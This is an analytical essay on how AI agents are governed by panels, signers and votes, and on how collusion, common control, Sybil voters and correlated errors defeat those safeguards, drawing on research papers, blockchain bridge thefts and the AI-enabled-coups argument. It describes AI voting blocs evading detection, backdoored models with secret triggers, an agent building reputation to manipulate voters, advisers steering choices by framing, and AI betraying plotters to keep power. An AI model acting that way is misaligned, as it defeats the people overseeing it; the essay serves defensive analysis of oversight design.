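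AgentCity's guarantees depend on eight trust assumptions. The first four are that the contracts keep the three branches apart, every economically significant action passes through the blockchain, the logs are complete and the cryptography is sound. The fifth is that nobody has broken into the computers where agents work outside the blockchain. The sixth is that the companies supplying the language models have not trained them to misbehave on a secret trigger. The seventh is that the suppliers of two automated scorers, which measure how far an agent has strayed from its usual behaviour, do not fail together. The eighth is that "a sufficient fraction" of the human adjudicators are competent and act in good faith.

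Ruan and Zhang state two equally important assumptions outside their numbered list. One is that most owners are reasonable. Their central claim is that if each agent answers to its owner, and most owners are reasonable, the agents will behave well collectively. But each agent has one vote, and an owner may have several agents. If nine reasonable owners have one agent each and an unreasonable owner has ten, the unreasonable owner holds 10 of the 19 votes. Owners must pay a deposit for every agent they register, which makes this expensive but doesn't rule it out.

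The other unnumbered assumption is that four AI clerks can be trusted. The Registrar ties each agent to its owner, the Speaker runs the debates, the Regulator briefs voters on the evidence, and the Codifier turns the winning proposal into a contract. The clerks cannot vote, and contracts limit what they may do. Ruan and Zhang treat all four as trusted infrastructure and leave the analysis of compromised clerks to future work. A dishonest Codifier would have difficulty altering a proposal, because software compares every contract with the version the agents approved. The Regulator is harder to check, because the briefing it gives voters before they debate can mislead them without breaking any rule that a contract could enforce.

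Ruan and Zhang require a panel of at least five adjudicators, derived from 2f+1 with f = 2, and recommend seven. Each adjudicator deposits the value of the agents' mission divided by the size of the panel, and can lose the deposit if two-thirds of the panel vote to take it. On this basis they put the cost of bribing a majority at 67–80% of the mission's value, and call such bribery economically irrational. But a briber who could capture the whole value would still gain 20–33% of it. The threat of losing the deposit is also weakest when adjudicators collude. On a panel of five, confiscation takes four votes, so two bribed members can block it. The design's separate watchdog mechanism would have to make up for that.

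Ruan and Zhang concede that AgentCity has no defence left if the adjudicators are corrupt and most of the voting agents are adversarial. The agents would pass harmful contracts, the software would enforce them, and nobody would intervene.

### Voters who act together

AgentCity's threat model includes coalitions of agents. Each agent ranks all the proposals on the ballot, and software compares the rankings of every pair of agents, using measures such as the overlap between their top choices and Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 on average for unrelated ones. The software flags pairs whose rankings are too similar and delays any proposal on which a suspected bloc holds a critical share of the votes.

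Ruan and Zhang plan to test this in a simulated economy of 200 agents over 200 rounds. At round 100, twenty agents with high reputations leave, a finished piece of work fails its audit, and fifteen adversarial agents arrive. Ten of the new agents avoid work, and the other five share instructions to submit identical rankings at the next vote. Ruan and Zhang preregistered a prediction that the software will identify at least 80% of such blocs within two rounds of voting, and a rate below 50% would count as a failure. They also predict that the human panel will react within two rounds of an alert and at least halve the bloc's influence.

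The paper has no results for either prediction. The experiments were still in progress, Ruan and Zhang had not yet chosen the main language model, and pilot runs with five agents had shown only that the set-up was feasible.

Even a success would provide little evidence about cautious colluders because, as Ruan and Zhang acknowledge, identical rankings are the easiest kind of coordination to detect. They plan exploratory runs in which the bloc agrees only on its top three choices, or only on which proposal to put first. They also admit that coalitions below a certain size may escape detection, and that a coalition that coordinates only on high-stakes votes may do so indefinitely.

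False accusations are also a problem. Two identical rankings of twenty proposals are more than six standard deviations from what unrelated voters would produce, but with five proposals the figure is about 2.4. Because five proposals can be ranked in only 120 ways, 100 agents ranking them at random would produce about 41 exact matches among their 4,950 pairs, compared with 10 pairs inside a bloc of five. Honest agents who had all read the Regulator's briefing would presumably match more often than random ones. The registered prediction sets no limit on how many honest agents the software may flag.

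The statistical test also looks weaker than the plan suggests. It uses ten runs, each with one bloc, and a significance level of 0.0083. A detector that finds half of all blocs would find nine or more of the ten with probability 0.0107, which is above that level, so a detector passes only if it finds all ten. A detector that finds 90% of blocs would do that about 35% of the time, but Ruan and Zhang put the test's power in this case at 80%.

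The simulation assumes that most of the governors are honest. A program with fixed rules plays the human adjudicators, so their good faith is built in. The simulation also assumes honest clerks, and Ruan and Zhang leave dishonest owners out of the experiment. In the smallest version, which starts with 50 agents, they count 23 adversaries among 65 agents after the shock, or 35%. They warn that this slightly exceeds a ceiling of one third, although they earlier defined the ceiling as a corrupt panel together with a majority of agents. If twenty honest agents also leave at that scale, as in the main experiment, the adversaries are a majority, at 23 of 45.

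*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) replaces ballots with payments. The people an agent affects pay, in a special currency, either to authorise it or to halt it. Each side's support is the square of the sum of the square roots of its payments, which favours having many backers over having a lot of money. If the authorising side has enough support and a large enough lead, the agent's chips receive a signed licence for a certain amount of computing. In the worked example, five supporters pay 4 each and one objector pays 36. The supporters score (5 × 2)² = 100 and the objector scores 36, so the agent runs even though the supporters paid only 20 in total.

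Chandra and colleagues leave resistance to collusion and false identities to an "external substrate", meaning another system that they do not model. Without that protection, the objector in the example could keep 12 and give 12 to each of two friends, who pay it in as their own. The objecting side would then score (3 × √12)² = 108, and the agent would not run. In general, dividing a sum equally among m people multiplies its weight by m. The objector would also lose no money, because the mechanism refunds all payments when the agent does not run, and pays a bonus to those who committed early. An identity check that blocks invented participants would not prevent this, because the friends are real people.

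The design allows people on the same side to organise. Its main theorem relies on this, because it covers only outcomes that no group could overturn by acting together. But it also requires each person to pay no more than the decision is worth to them, and the two friends break that condition.

Chandra and colleagues name several other parties everyone has to trust. Whoever holds the key that signs the licences is, in their words, "the governance authority". Hardware can prove which model ran and how much computing it used, but somebody has to judge whether the result was harmful, and they call this judge the genuinely trusted component of their model. The judge's findings are open to challenge and appeal. They also assume a safety ceiling that no amount of support can raise, and rely on it to deal with catastrophic harm. Whoever certifies that ceiling is therefore the most important governor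 in the worst cases, but the market has no power over the certifier.

They describe one form of misconduct, the agent manipulating the people who vote on it, as an open problem. A capable agent could behave well long enough to build a reputation, or persuade people directly, and then receive more computing power from the voters it had won over. These voters would be honest and wouldn't need to coordinate with anyone.

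### What signatures can establish

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) addresses a case much like the hospital agent's, in which an agent has halted and cannot decide for itself whether to resume. The paper proposes a three-part record called the Accountability Proof Block. The system supplies the evidence about the halt, a registered person (a "principal") supplies the decision, and that person's digital signature covers both, so that nobody can alter either unnoticed.

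The threat model covers outsiders, compromised software, and people who reuse old records or tamper with records in transit. It excludes compromised principals, whose keys an attacker has obtained. Fernandez adds that a principal can sign a malicious decision with their own key, and the record will be valid. He presents the block as a means of accountability that shows afterwards who made the decision. For higher stakes, he extends it to require k-of-n approval by different principals.

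He tested the extension with three principals, called Alice, Bob and Carol, and a threshold of two signatures. In 1,000 attempts, an attacker who had Alice's key added a forged signature from Bob. In another 1,000, the attacker submitted Alice's signature twice. The verifying software rejected all 2,000.

This shows that the software checks signatures and counts distinct signers correctly. Cryptographic theory predicts this, but the test is worthwhile because software can fall short of theory. In a related experiment, Fernandez submitted one genuine record 1,000 times. The software accepted all 1,000 submissions with the duplicate check off and only one with it on.

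The 2,000 rejections don't test whether two principals would agree to misuse their keys. In another 1,000 cases in the same experiment, Alice and Bob both sign, which meets the threshold of two, and the software correctly accepts them all. If Alice and Bob had agreed to restart a dangerous agent, their records would look exactly like these, and the experiment would count them as successes. More forgery attempts couldn't change this, because a signature doesn't show why somebody signed. Fernandez calls the property "Byzantine principal resistance", but it covers only attackers with fewer than k keys.

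The signatures don't prove that the evidence was true either. Compromised software cannot forge Bob's signature, but it can write a false account of the halt and show it to him. Since all k principals sign the same account, a false one could mislead them all. The experiments involved no human judgement, so they could not show how people would respond. In the main experiment, a program with fixed thresholds decided whether the agent should resume, and under its default settings it approved all 1,800 requests.

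*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, gives signatures a similar role in AAM/5C, a seven-layer model for the computer systems of large companies. AI agents in one layer propose an action, a policy engine in another accepts or refuses it according to written rules, and a third layer issues a token that permits it. New permissions need the signatures of two officers, the Intent Architect and the Policy Auditor, and a third person drafts the rules.

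Goujon's "non-collusion" hypothesis is that no layer except the one that decides can by itself widen what the agents may do, as long as intact components attest to the facts on which the decision rests. He calls the argument heuristic and says that a machine-checked proof has yet to be produced. Despite its name, the hypothesis does not address collusion, which takes at least two layers, because it covers only what one layer can do alone.

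The most useful part of his account lists what would be enough to corrupt the system. An attacker could compromise both officers, the software agent that governs the policy engine, any component that vouches for the engine's inputs, or the cryptography. Two of these routes need only a single component. The layer that issues the tokens also vouches for some of the facts that the policy engine uses, so it can distort the engine's decisions even though it has no power to make them. An attacker would presumably try the single components first, and the two-signature rule does not protect them.

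Either officer can tighten the rules alone, with immediate effect. Goujon reasons that a refusal creates no new security risk. That is fair for many office systems but would be wrong for hospitals that cannot work without the agent. His budget for a system of 500 components includes two full-time posts to cover all five human roles. The drafter and the two officers must be different people, but on that budget they may well belong to the same small team.

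### Designs that set collusion aside

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, divides the handling of an AI agent's action among four roles. A planner drafts the action, a gate approves or refuses it, an executor runs it, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule. Jing explicitly leaves collusion among several agents out of scope, but quotes an industry analyst's warning that agents, unlike people, can in effect approve their own requests "by routing through each other".

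The exclusion does less harm here than it would elsewhere, because the gate is an ordinary program with a file of 17 rules. It returns the same result whichever model proposes the action, and nobody can persuade or bribe it. On a benchmark of 313 cases, attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time when the agent acted directly and 7.7% of the time with all the defences on. The division of roles does not account for the whole drop. Two versions that differed only in the operating system's sandbox, which limits what a program can touch, had attack success rates of 30.8% and 7.7%.

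In some installations, a human still decides whether to grant an agent's request for wider access. Jing left this path out of the experiments, and remarks that humans can be persuaded. The auditor can review only what the log contains. When two processes wrote to the log at the same time, 9.66% of the records disappeared without warning, and with eight processes, 31.32% did. AgentCity's assumption that the logs are complete could fail in the same way, without anyone being dishonest.

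In *Towards Selection as Power*, de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), of the bank Santander, designed controls on which options an AI financial adviser may put before a human. Their premise is that an agent can steer a decision without breaking any rule, by leaving out options it doesn't favour. They assume the agent is capable, knows the rules and exploits any freedom the rules leave. They exclude collusion among several agents and "corruption or adversarial manipulation of the human principal", the person who decides. But their list of threats includes framing, where the agent influences that person by how it orders and words the options. They don't say where framing ends and manipulation begins, so it is unclear how much of the problem they claim to solve.

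| Design | Governors | Whom it presumes honest | Does it say so? | What happens if the presumption is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCity, by Ruan and Zhang | Voting agents and their owners, human adjudicators, AI clerks | Most owners, enough adjudicators, all four clerks, the suppliers of models | Yes, though not all in one list | Agents can pass harmful contracts and nobody stops them |
| Accountability Proof Block, by Fernandez | One human signer, or k of n | The signers, and the software that writes the evidence | Clearly for the signers, less so for the evidence | A dangerous agent resumes with a valid record |
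| AAM/5C, by Goujon | Policy engine, token issuer, two officers | The engine's governing agent, the components that vouch for its inputs, at least one officer | Yes | Agents gain permissions they should not have |
| Resourced Authority, by Chandra and colleagues | Paying stakeholders, key holder, judge of harm, certifier of the safety ceiling | The last three, and stakeholders not to share out money | Mostly | A few people can start or stop the agent, or harm goes unpunished |
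| Separation of Duties, by Jing | Gate, executor, auditor, sometimes a human who widens access | Any other agents and the human | Yes, as an exclusion | An agent obtains approval or access through somebody else |
| Selection as Power, by de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz | Controls on the options, human decision-maker | The human, and any other agents | Yes, as an exclusion | A choice that looks free follows the agent's preference |

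These six designs are not a systematic sample, so the table cannot show how common each presumption is. Ruan and Zhang cite a 2024 survey by Zhao, Wang and Peng of 52 systems in which several language models work together. It found that 68% let one agent decide or took a simple plurality vote, but it did not count how many designers had considered collusion among the voters.

### Whether it is reasonable to exclude collusion

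No k-of-n rule can withstand k governors who act together, so every designer has to presume something about the governors. A narrow threat model also makes good work possible. Jing could measure the gate against 313 cases because the adversary was a single agent with known powers, and Fernandez could prove his theorems because they concern keys and not the people who hold them. He regards this separation as an advantage because anyone can combine his record with any rules for who may sign. Openly excluding collusion is also better than not mentioning it, because it warns the reader.

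But power is divided in order to prevent collusion. If someone holds one of two keys and wants to do something forbidden, the obvious next step is to approach the other keyholder. Fernandez has better grounds for assuming that the cryptography won't be broken, since cryptographers have spent years attacking the signature scheme he uses and there is evidence that it holds. He offers no comparable evidence that Alice and Bob won't collude, and could not, because they are hypothetical.

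Exclusions also remain when people combine designs. The hospitals might reasonably buy Jing's gate to check the agent's commands, use Fernandez's records to authorise restarts, and let patients and staff vote by the method of Chandra and colleagues. The first design excludes collusion, the second leaves dishonest signers to measures outside the protocol, and the third leaves collusion to a system that somebody else must supply. None of the three layers would protect against governors who act together, and the hospitals could easily miss this even though each designer had disclosed the exclusion.

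Whether the exclusion is acceptable depends on the claim. "This software rejects forged signatures" describes only a component, so it can be true whatever the signers are like. "No one person can take control of this agent" describes a whole arrangement of people and machines, and supporting it requires evidence about the people. Fernandez moves from the first kind of claim to the second when he writes that governance capture requires the simultaneous compromise of at least k principals. He is correct if capture means stealing keys, but wrong if one principal can give the others orders.

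### What a complete assumption contains

The gaps in these designs suggest what a designer should write down before asking anyone to rely on a panel:

- The parties, by name or office. This includes anyone who prepares the evidence, registers the voters or certifies the limits, since they can change the outcome without casting a vote.
- How many of them may fail, in the same units as the rule. A majority of owners is no help if the agents have the votes, and "a sufficient fraction" is not a number that anyone can check.
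- What kind of misconduct the number covers. A stolen key, a bribe, an order from a superior and an honest mistake on false evidence may all produce the same signature, but a panel that withstands one may not withstand another.
- How long the assumption has to hold. Fernandez's software goes on accepting records that a principal's key signed before the date of its revocation, so a thief can use the key until somebody notices.
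- What people lose if the assumption is false. Goujon's list of what would corrupt his system is half of this, and the other half is what the corrupted system could then do.
- Who checks it, how and how often. A check needs some possible result that would lead people to give up the assumption.

For the five governors of the hospital agent, such a statement might read:

> While the agent is halted, at most two of its five governors (the manager, the safety lead, the auditor, the regulator's officer and the AI reviewer) will approve a faulty repair, whether because of payment, pressure, carelessness, false evidence or a software fault. If three do, the agent can again give itself permissions in every hospital it serves, until the monitoring program halts it. Twice a year, the regulator will review the governors' employers, fees and other ties, and will submit a repair with a planted fault.

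The planted fault is better at exposing carelessness than at exposing collusion, because colluders can safely refuse a repair they have no interest in. The review of employers and fees is more likely to expose collusion, and here the regulator could do most of it in a few minutes. Three of the five governors depend on the developer, so one company may be able to supply all three faulty approvals.

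## Separate governors under one controller

The hospital panel has five governors but may have only two controllers. The developer employs the manager and the safety lead and can dismiss either, so the panel has at most four controllers. The developer also built the AI reviewer and can change it with an update, which leaves at most three. If the developer also chooses and pays the auditor and can end the contract, it controls four votes and the regulator controls one. The software would still correctly count three approvals out of five, but the developer could supply all three and approve a restart alone.

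A panel's protection against wrongful approval can be measured by the smallest number of controllers who together determine k votes, since that many parties must go wrong before a wrongful approval is possible. The equivalent figure for wrongful refusal is the smallest number who together determine n−k+1 votes. For the hospital panel, both figures are actually one, although they are three on paper.

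A different threshold doesn't help much. With k = 5 the developer needs the officer's approval, but then either of them can block a sound repair. No rule can do better with two controllers, because it takes three to ensure that one wrong party can neither push through a bad change nor block a sound repair. Adding two auditors hired on the same terms would give the developer six of seven votes.

This method treats control as all or nothing, which is too simple when a governor is a person. The safety lead could refuse an order, resign and call a newspaper, so the developer can probably get her vote but can't be sure of it. The method works better for a signing key on the developer's server, because the developer can use the key without anyone else's consent. Cryptocurrency companies have used such keys as governors for years, and several have published accounts of how the keys failed.

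### Keys within one company's reach

People move money between blockchains through bridges, services that lock coins on one chain and release equivalent ones on another. Validators, computers that each hold a signing key, approve the releases, so a bridge is a k-of-n panel that guards a large sum.

The Ronin bridge, which served players of the game Axie Infinity, required signatures from five of nine validators to release money. Four dishonest validators should therefore have been unable to release money on their own or stop the other five from releasing it. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, the game's developer, Sky Mavis, held four of the nine keys. In November 2021, when it had more users than it could handle, Sky Mavis asked for help from the Axie DAO, a separate organisation that had a fifth validator. The DAO allowed Sky Mavis to sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement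 ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission.

An attacker then compromised one Sky Mavis employee, broke into the company's systems and gained control of its four validators. The attacker used the leftover permission to get the fifth signature and, on 23 March 2022, withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. The Block's *Sky Mavis plans to become a 'zero-trust organization'* (2022) put the theft at $600 million. Sky Mavis didn't notice for six days because it had no proper system for tracking large outflows. It found out on 29 March after users reported that they couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether, according to its first alert, which ChainCatcher reprinted.

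This didn't require anyone on the panel to be dishonest. Anyone who breaks into a controller gets all of its votes, so common control is dangerous even when the controller is honest. Sky Mavis responded by adding validators, with a target of 21 within three months and more than 100 in the long run. The new validators help only if other parties run them and Sky Mavis can't sign on their behalf.

Multichain, another bridge, may never have had separate governors. Its nodes used secure multi-party computation to control the money jointly. In the Singapore High Court case *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024), a customer claimed that the user agreement had described these nodes as "incapable of one-person control". On 7 July 2023, somebody moved more than US$127 million out of the bridge. A week later, as Blockworks' *Multichain* reported, the team disclosed that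 the node servers had been running under the chief executive's personal cloud account, and that Chinese police had detained him on 21 May. In the same statement, reproduced in a post on Binance, the team said that the node operators had lost access to the servers and that nobody else on the team could log in.

Dependence on one person first disrupted legitimate operations. The team couldn't complete a server upgrade without him, and users complained that money they had sent across the bridge never arrived, as DL News reported. The same dependence later allowed the withdrawals, which no properly divided panel should have approved.

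Multichain took no part in the case, so the court set out the facts mainly as the customer, the Fantom Foundation, asserted them, and the judge expressly made no finding on their merits. Who took the money is also still disputed. The foundation's head first dismissed the idea of an inside job but later told DL News that he couldn't rule it out. The evidence about who controlled the servers is better, because it comes from Multichain's own team and contradicts what the company had promised its users.

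### The thefts of 2026

Stolen keys and administrator access have overtaken faulty code as the main cause of losses in decentralised finance (financial services that run as smart contracts), according to Xakep's *DeFi-проекты потеряли $1,3 млрд из-за взломов в 2026 году* (2026). The article puts total hacking losses in the first eight months of 2026 at $1.3 billion or more.

The theft from AFX Trade, a derivatives exchange, closely resembles Ronin's. AFX's bridge had seven validators with a total of 10,000 votes, and a withdrawal needed two-thirds of them. BlockSec, citing AFX's post-mortem, traces the theft to 9 July, when somebody on Telegram tricked a developer into downloading malicious code. The attacker moved from the development environment into AFX's internal systems and eventually gained signing authority over the validators. On 22 July, the attacker used the keys of five validators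 to withdraw about $24.15 million. By Halborn's count, those five had 7,142 votes, more than the 6,667 needed. Unchained reported that the contract released the money as designed after the bridge's 200-second dispute period ended.

A single verifier, run by the messaging company LayerZero, confirmed each transfer on KelpDAO's bridge, but it relied on several internal and external servers for its information. LayerZero (2026) reports that an attacker deceived one of its developers on 6 March, stole session keys and tampered with the internal servers. On 18 April, the attacker knocked the external servers offline by flooding them with traffic. The compromised servers that remained confirmed a forged message, as Xakep describes, and KelpDAO lost tokens worth about $292 million. A panel that counts only the members who answer can therefore come under one party's control during a vote, if that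 party controls some members and can silence the rest.

LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026) blamed the loss on KelpDAO's use of a single verifier. Three weeks later the company conceded that it should not have let its own verifier work alone on high-value transfers, according to The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* (2026). Critics had pointed out that a single verifier was in effect the standard recommendation, and ForkLog reports that about 47% of LayerZero applications had a similar setup. A second verifier would have helped only if it got its information from different servers.

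Attackers can also reach a signing threshold when the signers are not under common control. On 1 April, Drift Protocol lost $285 million in 128 seconds. The attackers had spent months posing as a trading fund and meeting Drift's developers in person, and they had obtained approvals that Drift's security council signed in advance. Xakep's account suggests that they deceived the council rather than taking over its keys. But as at Ronin, the attackers misused an old approval that was still valid.

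### One provider behind many reviewers, one operator behind many voters

Suppose the hospitals buy five AI reviewers from five vendors, and four of the vendors send every request to a model that the same provider hosts. The provider can change four votes at once by updating the model or adding hidden instructions, and it can block them by cutting off service. Anyone who breaks into the provider can do the same. A vendor can escape some of this control by downloading an open model and running it on its own computers. The provider can't alter that copy later, but any secret trigger from training, which AgentCity's designers have to assume is absent, would still be there. (Reviewers can also make the same mistakes with nobody steering them, but that is a different problem.)

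A single operator can also pose as many voters. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this a Sybil attack, in which one agent appears as many distinct parties, and traces the classic version to a 2002 paper by Douceur. Where each agent has a vote and registration is free, unlike in AgentCity, an operator can add votes just by running more copies of the software. Algithami describes attackers who use seemingly independent agents to capture a quorum and approve malicious actions. The approvals can look procedurally correct, as the validators' signatures did.

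Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had over 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them, or one for every 88 agents. The researchers may have missed some people, and someone can run many agents without intending an attack. Still, the result of a vote there with one ballot per agent would have depended mostly on who had registered the most agents.

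Giving votes to coins instead of accounts removes the advantage of splitting coins among accounts, because a hundred accounts with one coin each have the same weight as one account with a hundred. But it also lets people buy control. In 2026, someone spent $20,200 on the governance tokens of Neutron, a blockchain in maintenance mode, as White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*. Those tokens were enough to pass a vote and take control of applications that held $9.5 million. The buyer took $1.8 million before the blockchains' operators stopped the rest.

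Someone who controls many accounts, known as Sybils, can benefit from them even in votes weighted by coins if voters may delegate. More accounts mean more chances to receive other people's votes, and each account needs only a tiny stake. *Effects of Vote Delegation in Blockchains* (2024) concludes that it is better to prohibit delegation if Sybils cannot be prevented. It also suggests recording everyone's stake before announcing a vote, so that new accounts don't count. This wouldn't stop an operator who had prepared the accounts months earlier.

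Technical identity standards don't yet solve the problem. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, found that only 2 of 13 Ethereum standards written directly for AI agents had reached final status. They consider how to count AI voters as distinct entities an open problem, and suggest three partial checks: fingerprints of the underlying models, statements from operators, and deposits. But unrelated operators may use the same model, an operator can lie, and a deposit only raises the price of each extra vote. Algithami also suggests requiring a mix of operators, jurisdictions and software, which would make an attack more expensive, though an operator could evade part of this requirement with shell companies.

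### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, apply a similar concern to whole states. A dictator's subordinates can refuse orders, as the safety lead can, and AI might replace them with systems that don't. The argument has roughly four steps:

1. Seizing and keeping power has required cooperation from many people, including soldiers, officials and workers, who could stop the attempt by refusing.
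2. Sufficiently advanced AI could do those people's work.
3. A small group could control that AI, by openly making it loyal to a leader, by building in a secret loyalty, or by keeping the most capable systems to itself.
4. A small group could therefore seize power with few or no human accomplices.

A plot with more accomplices is harder to keep secret. If each accomplice has an independent 5% chance of exposing it, a plot with 100 accomplices stays secret 0.6% of the time, compared with 60% for ten accomplices and 86% for three. Real plotters choose people for their loyalty, and accomplices influence one another, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect.

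The historical premise holds even for coups that small groups carried out while most of the army waited to see who would win. The plotters still depended on the soldiers who waited, because those soldiers could have intervened. In Moscow in August 1991, the plotters had tanks in the streets, but their attempt collapsed after troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building.

AI's ability to do the necessary work is less certain. Software can't guard a street without robots, and robots need factories, fuel and mechanics. Davidson and colleagues consider systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and they expect military competition to encourage hasty use of autonomous weapons. A plotter would also need to replace only enough of the people whose refusal would matter. This argument is stronger for seizing power than for keeping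 it, because a ruler who still needs millions of workers can face a general strike.

The premise about control seems the most open to dispute. Developers could train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, so that a plotter would have to overcome the AI's refusal as well. But if one company can retrain every copy, all those refusals depend on one controller, and the plotter may be running that company. The AI might also not be loyal to anyone. This should worry careful plotters and everyone else, because a plotter who had replaced the human staff would have few people left to supervise the AI, and it might betray the plotter and keep the power for itself.

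Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion may not follow, because courts, legislatures and rival states could also use AI to detect or resist a plot. Whether they could do so in time depends on how capable their systems are. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend sharing capabilities among several independent parties and auditing models for secret loyalties.

The argument that AI could reduce the number of people a plot needs is persuasive, but it doesn't establish by how much, and no coup has yet tested it. The bridge thefts show that someone who controls the approval system doesn't need the approvers' consent. They are a limited precedent because a ruler, unlike a thief, needs people to keep obeying afterward.

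### Testing for common control

An inspector can look for common control in at least six places, and each check misses something:

| What to check | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership: shareholders, parent companies and directors | Two auditors that belong to one group | Control without ownership, such as the permission at Ronin |
| Employment: who can hire, dismiss or promote each governor | The tie between the manager and the safety lead | Contractors, and officials who hope for a job at the developer |
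| Funding: how much of each governor's income comes from one source | An auditor that lives on the developer's fees | Money that passes through intermediaries, and favours |
| Hosting: who can log in to the servers or shut them down | Multichain's single cloud account | Separate accounts whose passwords one person holds |
| Software supplier: who provides and updates each governor's model | Five vendors that resell one model | A hidden trigger in copies that different parties run |
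| Delegated permissions: who can sign or approve for somebody else | The permission that nobody revoked at Ronin | Informal deference, and permissions granted after the inspection |

No single check is enough. A check of key ownership would have passed the Ronin panel in January 2022, because Sky Mavis owned one key fewer than the threshold. The inspector needs to add up, for each party, the votes it could determine by any of these means. Grouping governors who have some connection isn't enough, because connection doesn't always give control. If the developer pays the auditor and the regulator licenses the auditor, all three are connected, but the developer still doesn't control the regulator.

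An inspector could check for dependencies that the paperwork leaves out by suspending one administrator's access for an hour and seeing which governors can still vote. Something similar happened unplanned at Multichain in 2023, when the chief executive was detained and nobody could log in to the servers. The test shows who can stop the governors from voting, but not who can approve decisions in their place.

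The inspector could test whether one company's access is enough to authorize a request by asking a security team to start with that access and try to collect k valid signatures on a harmless request. Such a team might have found the leftover permission at Ronin before the attacker did. The test would not reveal that a chief executive can pressure a safety lead into signing. To detect such pressure, the inspector would have to find out whether anyone on the company's payroll had ever refused to approve a restart, and what happened to them afterwards.

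## Honest governors who make the same mistake

Suppose the hospital panel passes all of these checks. Nobody can dictate anyone else's vote, nobody is taking bribes, and all five governors want the right answer. They can still all approve a faulty repair if they judge it from the same logs and those logs don't record the fault.

Honesty and independence are different properties. Two governors are independent if a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. Two honest auditors who trained at the same firm and still use its checklist are not independent, though two corrupt officials paid by rival suppliers may be. Dismissing every dishonest governor therefore doesn't make the remaining votes independent, and a background check won't reveal a blind spot that the governor is unaware of.

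### Condorcet's theorem and effective votes

The mathematical case for asking several people instead of one goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. As Kohli (2026) summarises it in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, if voters are independent and each is right more often than chance, the accuracy of a majority vote rises towards certainty as the panel grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right about 65% of the time with three voters, 73% with nine and 98% with 101.

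Independence here means that, once the right answer is fixed, one voter's being wrong doesn't change the probability that another is wrong. Without independence, the theorem guarantees very little. If 100 of the 101 voters copy the remaining one, the panel is right only as often as that voter, 60% of the time.

Most real panels fall somewhere between these extremes. A formula that survey researchers use when their respondents resemble one another gives the number of fully independent voters who would be as informative as the actual panel:

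effective votes = n / (1 + (n−1)r)

Here n is the number of voters and r is the average correlation between their errors. To find r, we score each voter 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one over many cases, compute the ordinary correlation for each pair of voters, and average the results. The formula is based on the variance of the average vote. If the votes are independent, this variance is that of a single vote divided by n. Correlation between the votes multiplies it by 1+(n−1)r, giving the same variance as a smaller panel of independent voters.

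When the correlation r is 0, all n votes count, and when r is 1 there is only one effective vote. Nine judges with r = 0.44 have 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44) = 9/4.52, or about two effective votes. A hundred such judges would have only 2.24, because the number of effective votes can never exceed 1/r, which is about 2.27 here.

### What a single shared cause does

An average correlation can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose three reviewers each wrongly approve 5% of bad actions. If their errors are independent, at least two of them approve a given bad action with probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.73%. All three approve it with probability 0.05³, or 0.0125%.

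Now suppose that a fifth of each reviewer's errors come from one shared cause, such as a misleading document that all three rely on. One bad action in a hundred comes with such a document, and all three approve it. Each reviewer also makes enough independent errors to keep their total error rate at 5%.

| Rule for approval | Bad actions approved if errors are independent | Bad actions approved if a fifth of errors have one shared cause |
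|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 5% | 5% |
| Two of three | 0.73% | 1.5% |
| All three | 0.0125% | 1.0% |

The majority rule now lets through twice as many bad actions as before, and the unanimity rule eighty times as many. Unanimity let so few through before because it multiplied three small probabilities. The shared cause adds its full 1%, and extra reviewers who read the same document can't reduce it.

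Requiring unanimity also blocks more good actions. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of good actions, independently, a unanimity rule blocks about 14% of them and a majority rule blocks 0.73%. With independent errors, a designer might accept that loss to make wrongful approval 58 times rarer than under majority rule. With the shared cause, unanimity makes wrongful approval only about a third rarer.

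The correlation in this example is about 0.19, so the three reviewers have 2.2 effective votes. That is a modest drop from three, but the panel's chance of a unanimous mistake has risen eightyfold. Effective votes measure how steady a panel's average judgement is, and they are a poor guide to how often everyone fails at once. A designer who relies on unanimity needs a separate estimate of that chance.

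### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers tested the independence premise long before anyone put language models on panels. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. Its advocates assumed that programs written separately would fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) doubted this because people who work alone on a hard problem often make mistakes in the same places.

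Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each to write a program for a simplified missile-defence system that would decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 resulting programs on a million further cases and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

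The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected if their failures had been independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in pure mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot one of the two arrangements in which they do. As far as Knight and Leveson could tell, neither a shared teacher nor a bad specification caused these faults. Each common fault they had analysed involved programs from both universities, and the specification had already been used in an earlier experiment.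 The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes.

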